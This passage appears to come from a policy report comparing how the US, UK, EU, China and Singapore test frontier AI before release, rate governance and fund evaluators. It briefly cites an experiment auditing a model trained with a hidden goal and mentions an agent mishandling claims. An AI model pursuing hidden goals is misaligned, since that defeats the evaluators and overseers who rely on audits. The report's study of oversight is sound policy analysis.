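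| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and backup | Several agencies share the work; no public list | UK AISI tests; nobody can refuse release | AI Office for models, mostly national authorities for products | Cyberspace regulator and its provincial offices | Media and technology regulator runs testing schemes; others oversee their own sectors |
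| Bad news | Government reports stopped in June 2026; some private ones continue | UK AISI publishes criticism and has kept testing | Enforcement too new to judge | State publishes lists of approved services, not test results | Pilots publish lessons, with participants' cooperation |
| Income of evaluators | Developers usually choose and pay auditors | Public money for UK AISI; clients pay private firms | Developers normally pay; Commission can appoint its own experts | Company tests itself or hires a tester | Private testers work with companies that volunteer |
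| Capacity for each release | Too small outside the NSA | Best of the five, when developers supply the model | Growing, with outside help | Broad, but mainly for testing content | Small; relies on private testers |
| Effect of findings | Can delay a release, through informal pressure | Developers make repairs voluntarily | Commission can order changes or withdrawal | A service that fails cannot open to the public | Company decides |
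| Incident reports | State laws only | No general AI duty | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the Code | Within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | No general AI duty |
| Checks on evaluators | None for frontier work | Accreditation for certifiers, not frontier evaluators | Official designation for product assessors, not model evaluators | Officials repeat some company tests | No licence |

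China has the closest thing to compulsory testing before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service they offer the Chinese public that could influence public opinion, and file the results with the cyberspace regulator. A national standard lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. Provincial officials also put questions to the model themselves before the service can open to the public.

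This system assigns every task to someone and attaches consequences to the test results. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model says, including political speech that the government forbids, so a model that can break into a hospital's network could still pass. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file it. Because the regulator both sets political limits on speech and judges the results, outsiders can't tell whether it rejected a service for safety or political reasons.

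Singapore has concentrated on testing finished products. In May 2022 it announced AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular product, and that testers often had to examine a product's internal steps as well as its final answers. Singapore then turned the pilot into a permanent testing sandbox.

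A pilot like this would suit the claims agent very well, because a tester who followed each step could see the agent treating unreadable papers as missing. The pilot would do little about a frontier model's hacking ability. Participation is also voluntary, so the firms with the worst products can choose not to join.

### What the country indicators show

The broadest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the first annual report on the subject from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Published in November, the report records 130 yes-or-no facts about each of 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August, and groups them into 22 indicators. It rates each country on each indicator in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D.

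The "boundaries of responsibility" indicator comes closest to measuring who does what. It covers whether the law sets duties for developers, providers, deployers, end users and regulators. A country reaches tier A if it has duties for at least four of these groups and its authorities have acted on them, and tier S if it has duties for all five. Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six, reached either tier, which was one of the weakest results in the study. The proportion was similar for incident reporting, and only about a fifth of countries had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI.

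In these figures, a country can reach tier A without penalising anyone, because issuing formal guidance counts as acting on a duty. "No" means that researchers found no evidence, which favours governments that publish a lot. The indicator also leaves out evaluators, auditors and insurers, on whom much of a joint system depends. The EU has no entry of its own, although its laws count towards the results for France, Germany and Italy.

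General data protection law doesn't count either, because the indicator only counts rules that mention AI. Britain and Singapore rely mostly on older laws and voluntary guidance, so they would probably score lower than EU members, even though Britain has the strongest government testing body of the five. Clear legal duties and good testing are both valuable, but they don't always occur together.

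Several Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the study, as did researchers at the University of Cambridge and other foreign institutions. The results don't obviously favor China, since high-income countries did better overall than the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. The World Internet Conference asks readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

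Company practice does not follow national law very closely. The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that binding Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline on some indicators than Western ones. Yet in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got an overall grade of D- and DeepSeek an F. American companies got the three highest grades, led by Anthropic with a C+, but xAI also got an F, as did Mistral of France, which operates under the most detailed AI law. The EU could not fine model developers until August, so Mistral's grade next year will be a better test of that law. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its grades partly reflect how much a company discloses.

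### Are other countries ready for independent verification?

Fathom wants independent verification organisations (IVOs) to spread beyond the United States. In early 2026 it commissioned more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society and industry figures in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) concludes that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across countries. Fathom groups its findings into five factors that affect where outside evaluation can become established.

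Fathom, which commissioned the research, openly campaigns for IVOs. It takes no money from frontier developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but an advocate may still ask how a country could adopt its idea when the better question is whether the country should. The fifty interviews also average only about eight for each of the six places. They can reveal what influential people would support and what they think is missing, but not whether verification works, because none of the six places had a working system of licensed IVOs to judge.

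Fathom is right that evaluations are more valuable when several countries can use them. In the hypothetical release, British and European officials would also want to know about the hospital software, and evaluating it separately from scratch would be wasteful. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only later consider accepting one another's results. This order makes sense because the same model can get different results under different tests. Even then, countries should keep some tests of their own, or they will all miss the same flaws.

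### What each improvement costs

An evaluator that annoys a company may get less access next time. In Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, the only team that failed had the least access, so losing access can seriously weaken an evaluation. A legal right of access would help, but a company's staff could still answer slowly or interpret each request as narrowly as possible. Evaluators should publish how long the company took to answer their requests, as well as the refusals that Transluce already plans to disclose. It would be better to use both a friendly evaluator with full access and an independent one with very little, and compare their results, than to rely on either alone.

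Secrecy protects hospitals until their software is repaired, but it also makes every decision look suspicious. When the regulator announced on Day 7 that it had delayed a model because of its cyber abilities, it gave attackers a small hint, but it also showed the developer's competitors and customers that it was applying a rule. Officials can limit the harm from secrecy by setting an expiry date for each secret. The software's name became public with the repair on Day 12, and the test reports became public on Day 90, while a working method of attack might stay secret for years. The current American framework for testing models has no such dates, so outsiders can't tell when they will be able to judge it.

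Extra checks also delay people who want to use the model for defence. A second independent reviewer is clearly worthwhile if it cuts the share of missed flaws from 30 to 9 percent. A third reviewer of the same quality would catch only another 6.3 percent of the flaws, and less if it tends to miss the same ones as the others.

How much that third review hurts defenders depends on how long their advantage lasts. Open-weight models can match a closed model's cyber abilities in as little as four months, so defenders with early access may have only about 17 weeks before attackers can download something similar. Three consecutive three-week reviews would take more than half of that time. Reviewers working simultaneously on copies of the same model would need only three weeks.
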